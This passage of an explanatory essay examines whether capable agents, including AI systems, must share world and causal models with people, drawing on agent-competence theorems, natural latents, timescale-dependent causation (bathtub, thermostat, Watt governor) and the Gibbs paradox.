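If P is 0.5, n is 51 and δ is 0, the error is at most 0.1, so the extracted probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Longer goals can make up for poor performance. If δ is 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but the error is still at most 0.1 when n is 501.

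The bound is much less useful for rare events. If an accident has a probability of 1% and n is again 51, the estimate extracted from a perfect agent can be anywhere from zero to 3%. The agent could treat the accident as impossible, or as three times as likely as it is, without falling short on any of its goals.

Agents that only care about the next step don't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that we can infer nothing about any particular transition probability from the choices of even a perfect short-sighted agent. Roughly speaking, someone who wants a door open one second from now only has to know that pushing works better than pulling. Pushing is the better choice whether it works 90% of the time and pulling 10%, or pushing works 2% of the time and pulling 1%.

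They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those with longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. Even so, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent's average shortfall stayed within 4%, so agents that could handle goals four times as deep had about half the error. This is encouraging, though the environment was very small.

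### A table of one's own actions

If two agents have the same states and actions, and each agent's estimate of a probability is within 0.1 of the true value, their estimates are within 0.2 of each other. This convergence doesn't depend on how either agent thinks.

But the recovered model is only a table of the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the states the agent observes and the actions it can take. Ruth's table would have entries for raising X1 and forcing Y1 up, while Karl's would have entries for X2 and Y2. Both tables could be perfectly accurate even though they would have no actions in common.

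Neither table would contain an arrow between the dials. Richens and colleagues point out that when a state consists of two variables, X and Y, almost any table of transition probabilities fits both an arrow from X to Y and an arrow from Y to X. An agent can therefore plan perfectly with the table without knowing which way the arrow points. Agents that are competent at pursuing goals must agree about the results of the actions they share, but they need not agree about the arrows. Adapting to changed environments, as Richens and Everitt's agents do, takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

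Richens and colleagues hope that people could extract a capable AI's model in this way and use it to check the AI's plans. This could take many questions even in their small environment, where 20 starting states, 20 possible next states, 5 actions and 51 values of k give about 100,000 choices to put to the agent. The answers would also be in terms of the AI's own states and actions, so people would still have to translate them. And the proof shows only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan.

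### Bets about what an action will do

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes competence in terms of bets. A *test* pairs a sequence of actions with a set of outcomes. For example, one test is whether heating the building for an hour will bring it to 20 degrees. The agent bets yes or no, the heating runs for an hour, and the agent wins if it was right.

An agent's *regret* is the fraction of the best possible chance of winning that it throws away. Let p be the probability of a yes, m the distance between p and ½, and w the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. Its regret is then

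$$\delta=w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

If p is 0.9, an agent that makes the worse bet 10% of the time has a regret of about 0.09. If p is 0.51, it can make the worse bet every time and have a regret of only 0.04. An agent with good average results must therefore be mostly right where the evidence strongly favours one answer, but it can be wrong where the two answers are almost equally likely.

The agent also needs a memory. Suppose two buildings look the same now, but the boiler in one of them broke an hour ago. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two cases will bet the same way in both and lose in one. Nayebi proves this for agents that see only part of their surroundings and choose partly at random, a case Richens and colleagues had left open. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem in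 a similar direction and shows that agents can't avoid learning about their environment by randomising.

Yes-or-no bets don't reveal probabilities, because an agent should bet yes whether the chance is 60% or 90%. Nayebi instead offers the agent a choice between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance. With ten lotteries and no regret, the recovered probabilities have a typical error of at most 0.05.

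Nayebi notes that we can treat the recovered probabilities as the effects of interventions only if we assume that choosing an action is the same as intervening on it. This is a weaker assumption than Sofia needed, because it concerns the agent's own choice rather than a quantity downstream of it. It can still fail if the agent's choice depends on something our description leaves out, as with the person who checked the air pressure before pushing the barometer's needle.

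The probabilities also don't determine what would have happened under a different choice. Suppose two drugs each cure half the patients who take them. They might cure the same people, or each might cure everyone the other wouldn't. A human and an AI could agree about every prescription and still disagree about whether a patient who died on the first drug would have lived on the second.

Nayebi also proves something close to the claim that capable agents end up with the same model. If two agents' regret approaches zero, and neither remembers more than it needs for the tests on which one bet is clearly better, then their memories must encode the same distinctions between situations. One can therefore translate each agent's internal states into the other's without losing anything.

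The proof assumes that both agents face the same tests, and those tests include actions. Suppose a window is open in either the kitchen or the bedroom. A tenant with one thermostat, and one thermometer that shows the average temperature, will get the same reading either way and can forget which window is open. An AI with a valve and a thermometer in each room can try heating only the kitchen. Whether the kitchen reaches 20 degrees depends on which window is open, so the AI has to remember which one it is.

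If the AI's tests include all of the tenant's, its memory must distinguish any two situations that the tenant's must. The tenant's internal state can then always be worked out from the AI's, but the reverse isn't always possible. If each faces tests that the other doesn't, it may not be possible to work out either one's state from the other's. Nayebi makes the same point in general terms. Theorems of this kind can't show that an agent must make a distinction that is never tested.

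But the agent in these proofs only places the bet, and doesn't have to choose or perform the actions. That suggests we could bring an AI's distinctions closer to ours by testing it on what happens when *people* do things. An AI with no hands could still do well on questions about dropping cups and taking medicine, but it would have to keep track of whatever affects the outcome. Training a language model on accounts of what people did and what happened next is a rough version of this.

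### Why an agent might ignore what it can't do

However, limited computing power pushes agents that can take different actions toward different models, because each agent does better if it doesn't waste computation on actions it will never take.

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that model only their *affordances*, the actions likely to achieve what the agent intends in its current state. A robot whose gripper is next to a block can pick the block up. From across the room, the same movement would grasp nothing, so picking up the block is not an affordance there. An agent's affordances depend on its body as well as its surroundings.

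They prove a version of the competence theorem for these agents. If an agent plans well over long sequences of usable actions, its choices encode a *partial* world model, which is accurate for the usable actions and need not cover any others. The typical scale of the error is

$$\phi=\frac12\sqrt{\frac{1+\zeta}{n(1-\zeta)}}$$

As before, n is the depth of the tasks, and ζ is how far the agent's chance of success may fall short of the best possible. The agent may fall short by more than ζ, but only with a probability below some limit. If the depth is 100, ζ is zero and the limit is 1%, then φ is 0.05, and the chance of an error of 0.1 or more is at most about 1 in 2,500.

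Leaving actions out can greatly reduce search. Suppose a task requires one particular sequence of four actions. An agent that picks at random from 50 actions at each step needs about 6 million attempts on average, while one that picks from a shortlist of five needs 625. But if the shortlist omits a necessary action, the agent never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a small probability of trying actions that are not on the list.

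One test of the idea used a simulated robot arm that had to move coloured blocks close together. A search chose the arm's moves, using a language model to predict the result of each one. One version of the search considered every move, while in the other a language model first made a shortlist of the usable ones. With three blocks, the search finished the task in about five steps on average with the shortlist, but never finished within its limit of ten steps without it. With seven blocks, the average reward was 0.21 with the shortlist and −0.84 without.

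These averages come from only four runs, and the seven-block results with the shortlist varied a lot. The experiment measured how well the system searched, not what a trained agent has learned. Still, it illustrates why a capable agent might have a worse model of other agents' actions than of its own. A trading program that never handles cups can save effort by not learning how cups behave, unless one of its goals depends on them.

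### Summaries that two observers must share

The argument from the environment starts from what the agents can observe and assumes only that they are good at prediction. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same things but explain them with different hidden, or *latent*, variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable has a counterpart in Bob's model, whatever model he uses.

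We divide what they observe into two parts, X1 and X2, such as two places or two times. A latent variable Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions.

- **Mediation.** Once you know Λ, learning X1 tells you nothing more about X2, so P(x1, x2 | λ) = P(x1 | λ) P(x2 | λ).
- **Redundancy.** You can work out Λ from X1 alone, and also from X2 alone.

If someone rolls a loaded die 1,000 times, the die's loading is approximately natural. The first 500 rolls and the last 500 each give a good estimate of the loading, and once you know the loading, the first 500 rolls don't help you predict the last 500.

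Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is natural, Bob's latent variables determine it. The proof assumes that Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X1 and X2, and that Bob's variables satisfy mediation. Suppose Bob's variables didn't determine Alice's, so that it could still have either of two values. By redundancy, either X1 or X2 alone would be enough to tell which. Someone who knew Bob's variables could therefore still learn something about X2 from X1, which mediation rules out.

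The converse is also true. X1 and X2 each satisfy mediation, so Bob might use either one as his latent variable. Alice can be sure of a counterpart only if X1 and X2 each determine her variable on their own, which is what redundancy requires.

The theorem tolerates small errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with the same coin. The two results usually match. Given one batch, the average uncertainty about the other's result is 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. By the theorem, somebody who knows the coin's bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

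The theory gives a sensible answer for cholesterol. Suppose a patient gives two blood samples on the same morning and a laboratory measures LDL and HDL in each. Total cholesterol satisfies redundancy, since you can get it from either sample. But it fails mediation, because even if you already know the total is 200, you learn something new about the second sample when you find 150 units of LDL in the first. The pair of LDL and HDL levels satisfies both conditions. If the laboratory reported only totals, however, the total would be the natural variable.

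A doctor who sees only total cholesterol and an AI that sees LDL and HDL can therefore use different variables without either having chosen badly. The theorem guarantees that the AI's variables determine the doctor's (here, by adding LDL to HDL), but it doesn't guarantee the reverse.

Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if some function of X1 always equals some function of X2 and the two parts are independent given that shared value. In most interesting cases, the natural latent is only approximate.

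### When somebody acts

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't include actions, which limits what it can show about causes. Before Ruth and Karl touch their knobs, both know that the two dials always match. The number on the dials is a natural latent, because you can read it off either dial and, once you know it, you can't learn anything more about one dial from the other. Ruth and Karl must therefore share that number, but they can still draw opposite arrows between the dials.

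Wentworth partly concedes this point in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), a review of his and Lorell's research. He writes that natural latents might identify the variables that belong in high-level laws but reveal little about the laws themselves. Those laws make up most of the content of a causal model.

Actions can also break the assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. Suppose a thermostat keeps two rooms at the same temperature, which the tenant sets. That temperature is natural, because a thermometer in either room reveals it. If the AI instead sets each room's valve at random, you can't infer one room's temperature from the other's, so "the temperature of the flat" no longer satisfies redundancy. A tenant who doesn't know about the valves will also still predict that the rooms match, while the AI predicts that they won't, so the theorem doesn't apply.

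The theorem still holds for each action separately if Alice and Bob agree about what will happen after that action. They can agree about what will happen after the thermostat goes up, and after somebody opens a particular valve, without expecting the same things overall. The natural variable may differ from one action to the next. The competence theorems suggest that two capable agents will agree about the effects of actions they can both take. For actions that only the AI can take, a person might have to learn what to expect by watching.

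Two agents whose predictions approximately agree can still have very different natural latents. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Wentworth and Lorell describe a cable that carries a message a million bits long. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the cable is broken and the output is random. Each gives the other's view a chance of about 1 in 2⁵⁰, or one in a million billion. Alice's natural latent is the whole message and Bob's is empty, although by a standard measure their predictions are only about 50 bits apart.

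The failure is less alarming than it sounds, because Alice and Bob have such different expectations that seeing the output would astonish one of them. But two agents can easily differ this much if they can act on the world in different ways. Somebody who had secretly cut the cable would have Bob's expectations, while everyone else would reasonably have Alice's. One commenter suggested that the measure of distance between two agents' predictions should account for interventions, which seems right if the purpose is to compare agents who act.

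Wentworth and Lorell offer a partial fix. If Alice and Bob construct their latent variables in a particular way, they will agree, to within about 100 bits, on what each value implies for the message. They later proved that the method works more generally, but with a bound that weakens as the number of observed variables grows.

Another of their results is more promising for agents that act. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* considers a mixture of several probability distributions. If a variable is natural for the mixture, and stays just as natural when the proportions of the mixture change slightly, then it is approximately natural for each distribution in it. Each distribution could describe what happens after one action, and the proportions could be how often people take each action. A variable that met both conditions would then remain a good summary even if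 people began to favour different actions.

The guarantee is weak for rare actions, because the limit on the error for an action is the overall error divided by that action's share of the mixture. An overall error of 0.01 bits could mean an error of up to 0.02 bits for something people do half the time and up to 1 bit for something they do 1% of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover an action that only an AI can take and that was never part of the mixture.

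### Whether the world or the observer does the work

Wentworth thinks that the best summaries of a physical system depend mainly on the system itself. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he argues that collisions in a gas quickly make everything about its later motion unpredictable except a few quantities, such as its total energy, and that this is as true for an alien or a superintelligence as for a human.

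Pressure doesn't help an agent that cares only about where one particular molecule is, so one objection is that the right summary depends on what the agent wants to know. But unless the agent can measure the gas with extraordinary precision, nothing will help it predict where that molecule will be much later, so it isn't missing a better summary. This reply relies on a limit on what the agent can observe. An agent with different senses has different observations to summarise, and could find different summaries natural.

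In the essay *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood takes the objection further, arguing that when two minds share concepts, it is almost entirely because they are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera can look at the same scene as one with a colour camera, but it will never form the concept "blue". Honeybees have a concept for the dance that tells them where to find nectar, while people needed years of study to understand it.

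Harwood describes a game to isolate the effect of goals. It is played on a six-by-six board whose squares are each black or white. Two systems see the whole board, can make the same moves and have the same limits on memory. One scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other scores points for black squares in the central block of 16 and white squares around the edge. Harwood expects that the first will divide the board into top and bottom and the second into middle and edge.

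That seems right, but the two systems only summarise the board differently. They have the same fine-grained model of it, so they don't disagree about causes. Both models include the fact that flipping a white square makes it black, and each system could predict how any move would affect the other's score if someone explained the rules.

More broadly, Harwood complains that defenders explain away every counterexample. If the claim is only that minds with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals will share concepts, it is true almost by definition.

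Wentworth replied in the comments that he is claiming more than that. He accepts that the systems have to interact with much the same environment, but not that they need similar senses or goals. Like Evans and colleagues, he points out that instruments can make up for missing senses. He says it would count against his view if agents with different goals did not converge, provided the goals require general-purpose abilities and the agents have them. On his account, each environment has a discrete set of natural concepts. Weaker agents use some of them, and very capable agents can pick up nearly all when they need to.

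He doesn't think that capable agents *have* to use these concepts. An agent could simulate every particle instead, but that would take an astronomical amount of computation. His prediction that agents will converge therefore depends on how hard the alternatives are to compute, which may differ between an AI and us. Tracking LDL and HDL separately for a million patients is hard for a doctor and trivial for a computer, so an AI has less reason to use only total cholesterol. The argument is much stronger for summaries that save so much computation that no realistic computer could do without them.

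Other commenters looked for reasons agents with different goals might still need each other's concepts. One proposed putting both of Harwood's systems on the same board. Each would then have to predict the other's moves, so the first would need the idea of the edge and the second the idea of the top half. Similarly, an AI that works among people has to predict what they will do, which gives it a reason to learn human concepts even if it has no other use for them.

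Another commenter argued that only a few parts of an environment give much control over it in the long run, so agents with long-term goals will want to control the same ones. If so, the actions available to different agents would tend to converge. For example, an AI that needed to pick up cups could get a robot arm. The theorems about shared actions would then cover more and more cases.

People can also extend their repertoires, for instance by having a computer open and close the valves in a building. But a person who tells the computer to keep everyone comfortable takes only one action, which the computer carries out through thousands of its own. The person could become very good at predicting the result of the instruction without learning what any valve does.

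## Whether finer or faster actions reverse causal arrows or only add detail

Two agents' repertoires are *nested* if one agent can do everything the other can and more, and they *cross* if each agent can do something the other can't. The AI with a valve in every room and the tenant with one thermostat have nested repertoires, because the AI can do whatever the thermostat does by opening all the valves equally. If the tenant can also open the windows and the AI can't, their repertoires cross.

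When repertoires are nested, the agent with more actions may be able to rebuild the other's model. The AI can consider only the tenant's actions, predict the temperature of every room after each one, and take the average. In general, if τ is the map that summarises a fine state x as a coarse state y, then for every action a that both agents can take,

$$P(y\mid a)=\sum_{x:\,\tau(x)=y}P(x\mid a)$$

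The tenant can't rebuild the AI's model from an average alone. To rebuild the tenant's model, the AI has to know which summary the tenant uses, and the rebuilt model stays accurate only while the AI leaves the individual valves alone.

When each agent can take actions the other can't, neither can rebuild the other's model in this way. The AI may know nothing about what opening a window does. The two might share only a coarser model, in which heating warms the building and cold air cools it. Or they might both learn a finer model of how heat moves through the building, which would cover both valves and windows. If agents can always find such a finer model, new actions only add detail to what people already know. Otherwise, a new set of actions might reverse a causal arrow in a way nobody could explain from a shared description.

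### A bathtub at two speeds

Differences in speed produce the most striking apparent reversals. In 1994, Iwasaki and the economist Herbert Simon analysed a bathtub with the tap running and the plug out. The philosopher Weinberger uses this example in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations* to show how causal models vary with timescale.

Let D be the depth of the water in centimetres. Measure the inflow, Q_in, and the outflow by how many centimetres of depth they add or remove per minute. Deeper water presses harder on the drain, so suppose the outflow is K·D, where K is larger for a wider drain. The depth then changes at the rate

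$$\frac{dD}{dt}=Q_{\mathrm{in}}-K\cdot D$$

If Q_in is 10 and K is 0.5, the depth settles at 20, where the outflow is also 10. The table shows what happens when someone takes one of three actions from that state.

| Action | Depth at once | Outflow at once | Final depth | Final outflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour in a bucket that adds 10 to the depth | 30 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Halve K by narrowing the drain | 20 | 5 | 40 | 10 |
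| Double the inflow | 20 | 10 | 40 | 20 |

The bucket's effect fades because the deeper water drains faster than the tap replaces it. After t minutes the outflow is 10 + 5e^(−t/2), which is about 13 after one minute and 10.03 after ten.

Suppose a tap is running into a tub with an open drain. Someone who checks the outflow within a second of each action will find that pouring in a bucket of water raises it and that opening the tap further doesn't, so she will conclude that depth causes outflow. Someone who checks an hour after each action will find that the bucket made no difference. He will also find that narrowing the drain doubled the depth without changing the outflow, while doubling the inflow doubled the outflow, so he will conclude that inflow causes outflow and depth doesn't.

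The arrow between depth and outflow even reverses. Simon had proposed that causation follows the order in which one can solve a system's equations. For the fast observer, the tub's history fixes the current depth, and multiplying that depth by K gives the outflow, so the arrow runs from depth to outflow. For the slow observer, the water has settled, so the outflow must equal the inflow. Dividing the outflow by K then gives the depth, so the arrow runs from outflow to depth.

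But the fast observer means the outflow now, while the slow observer means the outflow once the water has settled. If we add times to the variables, the depth at noon affects the outflow at noon, which affects the depth a minute later. We can get the fast observer's arrow from the equation for dD/dt by treating the current depth as given, and the slow observer's by setting dD/dt to zero. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013) shows more generally how to derive a causal model without times from the equilibrium behavior of differential equations.

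The fast observer can learn everything the slow one knows by waiting an hour, but the fast model can't be derived from the slow one. If a tub has the same tap and drain but twice the floor area, every change takes twice as long, but the water settles at the same depth. The slow observer therefore can't distinguish the two tubs, however many experiments he does.

The bathtub example supports only the claim that an agent's causal model depends mildly on which actions it can take. An agent's speed determines which arrows are useful to it, and a single model that includes time explains both sets. An AI that acts faster than people should be able to understand why our slower model works, provided it can also wait and keep an action going, which not every fast agent can do. A trading program that has to sell everything by the end of each day can act within milliseconds, but it can't hold shares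 for a year as a pension fund can. Each can act in ways the other can't, so each may have to learn the effects of the other's actions by watching.

Some brief actions have permanent effects. With the tap off and the plug in, the water stays at whatever depth it has reached, so if a bucket adds 10 centimetres, even the slow observer will notice the change. Blom and Mooij (2018), in *Generalized Structural Causal Models*, show that ordinary causal models can't in general describe such systems completely, because their final state depends on their starting state. Similarly, a push lasting a tenth of a second can permanently break a vase.

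### Why different speeds need different models

Simon explained more generally why a system can look so different at different speeds. He imagined a well-insulated building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Heat crosses the partitions quickly and the walls slowly. Such a system is *near-decomposable*. Over short periods, its parts behave almost independently, and over long periods each part depends on the others only through some total or average.

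Suppose two rooms have two identical cubicles each, and someone warms one cubicle by 4 degrees. Within minutes, both cubicles in that room are 2 degrees warmer than at the start, and the other room has hardly changed. By the next day, all four cubicles are 1 degree warmer. An agent that acts and observes over minutes will draw no causal arrow between the rooms, whereas an agent that works over days will draw one, but it won't matter to that agent which cubicle was warmed.

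The bathtub also has a fast process and a slow one. The outflow adjusts almost immediately to the current depth, while the depth changes more slowly, driven by the difference between inflow and outflow. The dynamic model represents these processes separately, so it can include both observers' causal arrows.

Timescale also affects which variables one can treat as set from outside the model. In Weinberger's example, rainfall affects the wheat harvest over a few years, but the harvest doesn't noticeably affect rainfall. Over a century, farming changes the climate, so a model of that period needs an arrow back from wheat to rain. Weinberger argues that dependence on timescale is an indispensable feature of causal models. To build one, we have to assume that some things are independent of others, and whether that is a good assumption depends on the timescale.

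This claim has some merit, though it is stronger than the bathtub alone supports. Even the dynamic equation assumes that the tub doesn't affect the tap and that the outflow responds instantly to depth. A faster observer would see a short delay while the pressure at the drain built up. But a model that includes this delay also explains why people who measured the tub once a second could ignore it. If every faster model explains the slower ones, an AI that acts faster than we do has a more detailed model but doesn't need to reject ours at the speeds where ours works. Weinberger's argument is a reason to doubt that there is a final model, valid at every timescale, that could settle all disagreements between us and the AI.

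### Holding a variable still

The slow observer's model fits all his results so far, but it may mislead him as soon as he can do something new. In *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, Dash (2003) proves that it can matter whether we first let a variable in a dynamic model settle or first intervene to hold it at a fixed value. The order of intervening and summarising can matter in a similar way.

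Suppose a machine holds the bathtub's depth at 30 by adding or removing water as needed. If we fix the depth in the dynamic model and then wait, the outflow stays at 0.5 × 30 = 15, which is what the real outflow would be. If we let the water settle first, we get the slow model, in which outflow depends only on inflow, so fixing the depth leaves the outflow at 10.

The slow model does worse if somebody seals the drain and pumps out 12 centimetres a minute. It predicts a depth of 24 centimetres, because it calculates depth as outflow divided by K. But the water drops by 2 centimetres a minute from a depth of 20, and the tub is empty in ten minutes. The depth used to settle because deeper water drained faster, and the pump has removed that feedback. Dash shows that holding certain variables fixed makes the system unstable in a whole class of models, and argues that such systems are common.

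The kind of action also matters, not only its speed. The bucket gives the depth a brief shock, while the depth machine clamps it. An observer who could clamp the depth would discover that it affects the outflow, even if he looked only once an hour.

Dash also simulated what someone would learn from data alone. He generated 10,000 records of a bathtub at each of 29 timescales, gave them to a standard program for finding causal graphs, and repeated this 50 times. His model included the pressure at the drain, making five variables, and its pressure and outflow took time to adjust. At the start, the correct graph had no arrows, because each variable still had its random initial value. As pressure and then outflow adjusted, the correct graph gained an arrow from depth to pressure and then one from pressure to outflow. Once the depth had settled, the correct graph was the slow observer's. The program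 recovered all four graphs in that order, but between 20 and 750 time steps it never found any of them.

Dash concludes that people shouldn't rely on a causal model learned from a settled system to predict interventions, at least without knowing the dynamics. Weinberger, in *Intervening and Letting Go*, defends such models with an example Dash also uses, a gas in a cylinder with a piston on top. The gas's pressure times its volume is proportional to its temperature. If the piston can move, the weight on it determines the pressure at which the gas settles, so heating the gas from 300 to 330 kelvin expands it by 10% and leaves the pressure unchanged. If a pin holds the piston in place, the same heating raises the pressure by 10% and leaves the volume unchanged.

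When the piston is free to move, pressure and temperature determine the gas's volume, but when a pin holds the piston in place, volume and temperature determine pressure. Dash objects that the free-piston model can't predict what happens when someone puts the pin in. Weinberger replies that the pinned model can't predict what happens when someone takes the pin out, and that releasing a variable is as much an action as fixing it. Each model is right for one arrangement, and both follow from a dynamic model of how the piston moves.

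Suppose two laboratories can both heat the gas, but only the first can add and remove weights, and only the second can pin the piston at different heights. They draw opposite arrows between pressure and volume, which are variables physicists actually use, much as Ruth and Karl do between their dials.

An interventionist might object that only one of these arrows is genuine. Adding a weight pushes the piston down, and the shrinking volume raises the pressure, so a fast observer would see volume affecting pressure even with the pin out. Weinberger admits that it is hard to find an action that indisputably counts as an intervention on the gas's pressure. He instead defends the free-piston arrow by arguing that, with a given weight on top, the settled pressure is the same at every temperature but the settled volume isn't, so temperature changes how volume depends on pressure. This is a reasonable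 argument for keeping the arrow in a model of settled values, but it doesn't show that the laboratories would still disagree once both had watched the piston move.

Weinberger seems right that neither settled model is defective, but Dash's warning matters more in practice, because nothing in the slow bathtub model would alert its user to the danger of the pump. If an AI had learned about an economy or a power grid only from stable periods, its model might fit those periods perfectly and still fail when the AI first held something fixed. People who had learned from the same periods would have the same problem, so they would struggle to correct the AI's model.

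### Causes that regulation conceals

A slow observer can also miss a cause because something keeps correcting its effects, as sweating does when it keeps a body cool. Biologists call the result *homeostasis*, and Weinberger (2023) also applies the word to machines in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*.

Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, and the room loses 0.1 kilowatts of heat for each degree it is warmer than the air outside. When it is 0 degrees outside, the heating has to supply 2 kilowatts. If someone turns on a one-kilowatt oven, the room starts to warm, the thermostat cuts the heating to 1 kilowatt, and the temperature returns to 20. An agent that checks the room every few minutes can see that the oven warms it. An agent that checks once a day will find that neither the oven nor the weather has any effect on the temperature.

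Many methods for learning causal graphs assume *faithfulness*, which means that when one variable causes another, the two will vary together. Researchers already knew that this assumption fails when effects cancel, as when a drug lowers blood pressure but also makes people crave salt, which raises it. They often dismiss such cases because exact cancellation seems improbable. Weinberger points out that this defence doesn't work for homeostasis. A thermostat responds to whatever the temperature does, so the cancellation doesn't depend on coincidence, and we should expect these failures to be widespread.

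Regulation can reverse arrows too. Weinberger's main example is the Watt governor, which steadies a steam engine. Two weighted arms spin with the engine. When it speeds up, they swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. Over a short period, engine speed determines the angle of the arms. Over a long period, the engine's workload determines how much steam it needs, and therefore the angle of the arms. The engine settles at the speed that keeps them at that angle, so in the model of settled values, the angle causes the speed. A permanent increase in workload leaves the engine running a little slower, but a brief change has no lasting effect.

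Weinberger thinks the slow observer of the room is right that the oven isn't a cause of the room's temperature in the long run. He also suggests that regulation helps make simple causal models possible, because it stops many small disturbances from affecting everything else. A tenant, for example, can use the thermostat without keeping track of every oven and open door.

That is true as long as the regulator can hold the temperature steady. Suppose the heating can supply at most 4 kilowatts. If the temperature outside falls to −30 degrees, the room settles at 10, and the weather now has an effect that years of daily readings didn't show. The slow observer could have seen this risk in the heating bill, which rose whenever the weather got colder, but not in the room's temperature. An AI that could switch the heating off for a few minutes would find the connection between the weather and the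 room's temperature at once.

In this case faster actions add an arrow that was missing from the slow model, and a dynamic model explains why it was missing. The practical difference is still large, because an AI might know several ways to push a regulated system past its limits when people who had only seen it working thought nothing could disturb it.

### Two kinds of argon

Finer actions raise a different problem in thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work, because what an agent can separate seems to affect how much disorder there is. Put equal amounts of two different gases in the two halves of a box, at the same temperature and pressure, and remove the partition. The gases mix, and a quantity called entropy rises. Here, the rise multiplied by the temperature is the work that someone could have obtained by mixing the gases in a more careful way. If n is the total number of moles, R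 is the gas constant and f is the fraction of the gas that is of one kind, the rise is

$$\Delta S=-nR\left[f\ln f+(1-f)\ln(1-f)\right]$$

For equal amounts of the two gases, the entropy rise is nR ln 2. J. Willard Gibbs noticed in the 1870s that the rise is the same however similar the gases are, as long as they differ at all. If they are identical, the rise is zero. It is strange that an arbitrarily small difference should matter so much, and this became known as the Gibbs paradox.

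Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, argues that Gibbs had already explained the paradox. He imagines that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which are identical except that only A2 can pass through Whifnium, a rare material nobody has discovered yet. Physicists therefore say that nothing happens when two samples of argon mix, and every measurement they can make supports this.

Later, somebody makes a piston out of Whifnium, puts it next to the partition and takes the partition away. A2 spreads through the piston until its pressure is the same on both sides. A1 can't get through, so it pushes the piston as it expands, and the piston can lift a weight. A second invented material, Whafnium, lets A1 through and blocks A2, so a piston made of it moves the other way and does more work.

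For one mole of argon, half of each kind, nR ln 2 is about 5.8 joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, the two pistons together can produce about 1,730 joules of work, enough to lift a kilogram 176 metres. Anyone who just removes the partition loses the chance to get this work. Yet the gases may mix in exactly the same way, down to the path of every atom, whether or not anyone knows about Whifnium.

Two physicists can therefore give different entropies for the same gas and both be right. Jaynes explains that entropy describes the class of atomic arrangements that match the large-scale quantities someone has chosen to measure or control. A physicist who can sort A1 from A2 can control one more quantity, so she divides the arrangements into smaller classes.

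To someone who doesn't know about the two kinds of argon, she seems to break the second law of thermodynamics. That person sees a gas start and end in the same state while 1,730 joules of heat leave the surroundings and turn entirely into work. Jaynes adds that a third person, who knew that A2 was itself a mixture of two gases, could seem to the expert to break the law in the same way, and so on without end. He advises anyone who sees an apparent violation to look for a variable they have missed. The same advice would be sensible for people who saw an AI do something their physics seemed to rule out.

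The expert can do everything the earlier physicists could, and more, and she can easily rebuild their model. Jaynes notes that physicists who don't use the new pistons can go on treating all argon as one gas and predict as well as before. The expert's causal model adds an arrow from removing the partition to the amount of work she can still get out of the box, without reversing any of the old arrows.

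Two people can also each have an action the other lacks. Suppose one owns the Whifnium piston and can get about 865 joules from the expansion of A1, while the other owns the Whafnium piston and can get the same amount from A2. They share the coarse model of argon as a single gas, which is useless for predicting either result. But they could also share the finer model with two gases, and then each could work out what the other's piston would do.

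### Heat and work for different agents

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell thought this sort of dependence went much further. *Statistical mechanics and thermodynamics* (Myrvold 2011) sets out and defends Maxwell's view. Heating a gas and doing work on it both transfer energy to its molecules. We call the transfer work when the motions involved are large and orderly enough for us to direct, as when a piston moves, and heat when they are too small, numerous and irregular for us to follow.

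On this view, a being that could track and catch every molecule would see no difference between heat and work, and a being that couldn't use any form of energy would have no idea of wasted energy. Only agents that can control some kinds of energy but not others need the distinction. Maxwell compared this to a notebook that looks muddled to most people who can read but clear to its owner.

Physicists define entropy in terms of heat, so entropy also depends on an agent's abilities. Myrvold calls such concepts *means-relative* but denies that they are subjective. Whether someone owns a Whifnium piston is a physical fact that doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

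Some physicists want a distinction between work and heat that doesn't vary between agents. Marletto (2016), in *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics*, proposes exact laws that hold at every scale and make this distinction exact. *The information-theoretic foundation of thermodynamic work extraction* bases the distinction on whether states can in principle be told apart. It proves that if one can reliably extract different amounts of work from a system prepared in different states, those states must be distinguishable.

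If this approach succeeds, there may be a fact about how much work the best possible agent could get from a box of argon. That would weaken Maxwell's claim that heat and work have no meaning apart from somebody's abilities. Quantities defined relative to an agent's means would still be useful, because an engineer without the pistons needs to know how much work she can get.

Wallace (2023), in *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility*, separates what depends on an agent's control from what doesn't. The rule that entropy never falls holds only for agents whose actions can't pick out certain details, and an agent with finer control can break it. Wallace gives a more realistic version of Jaynes's story, with two boxes that contain different isotopes of chlorine. To people who can't tell the isotopes apart, someone who can will appear to have cooled the gases by a miracle.

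Other facts are the same for every agent. The total energy never changes. Nobody can keep extracting work from a single body of uniform temperature, or keep moving heat from a colder body to a hotter one without using energy from elsewhere. Wallace argues that these last two limits apply even to an agent with complete control over every molecule.

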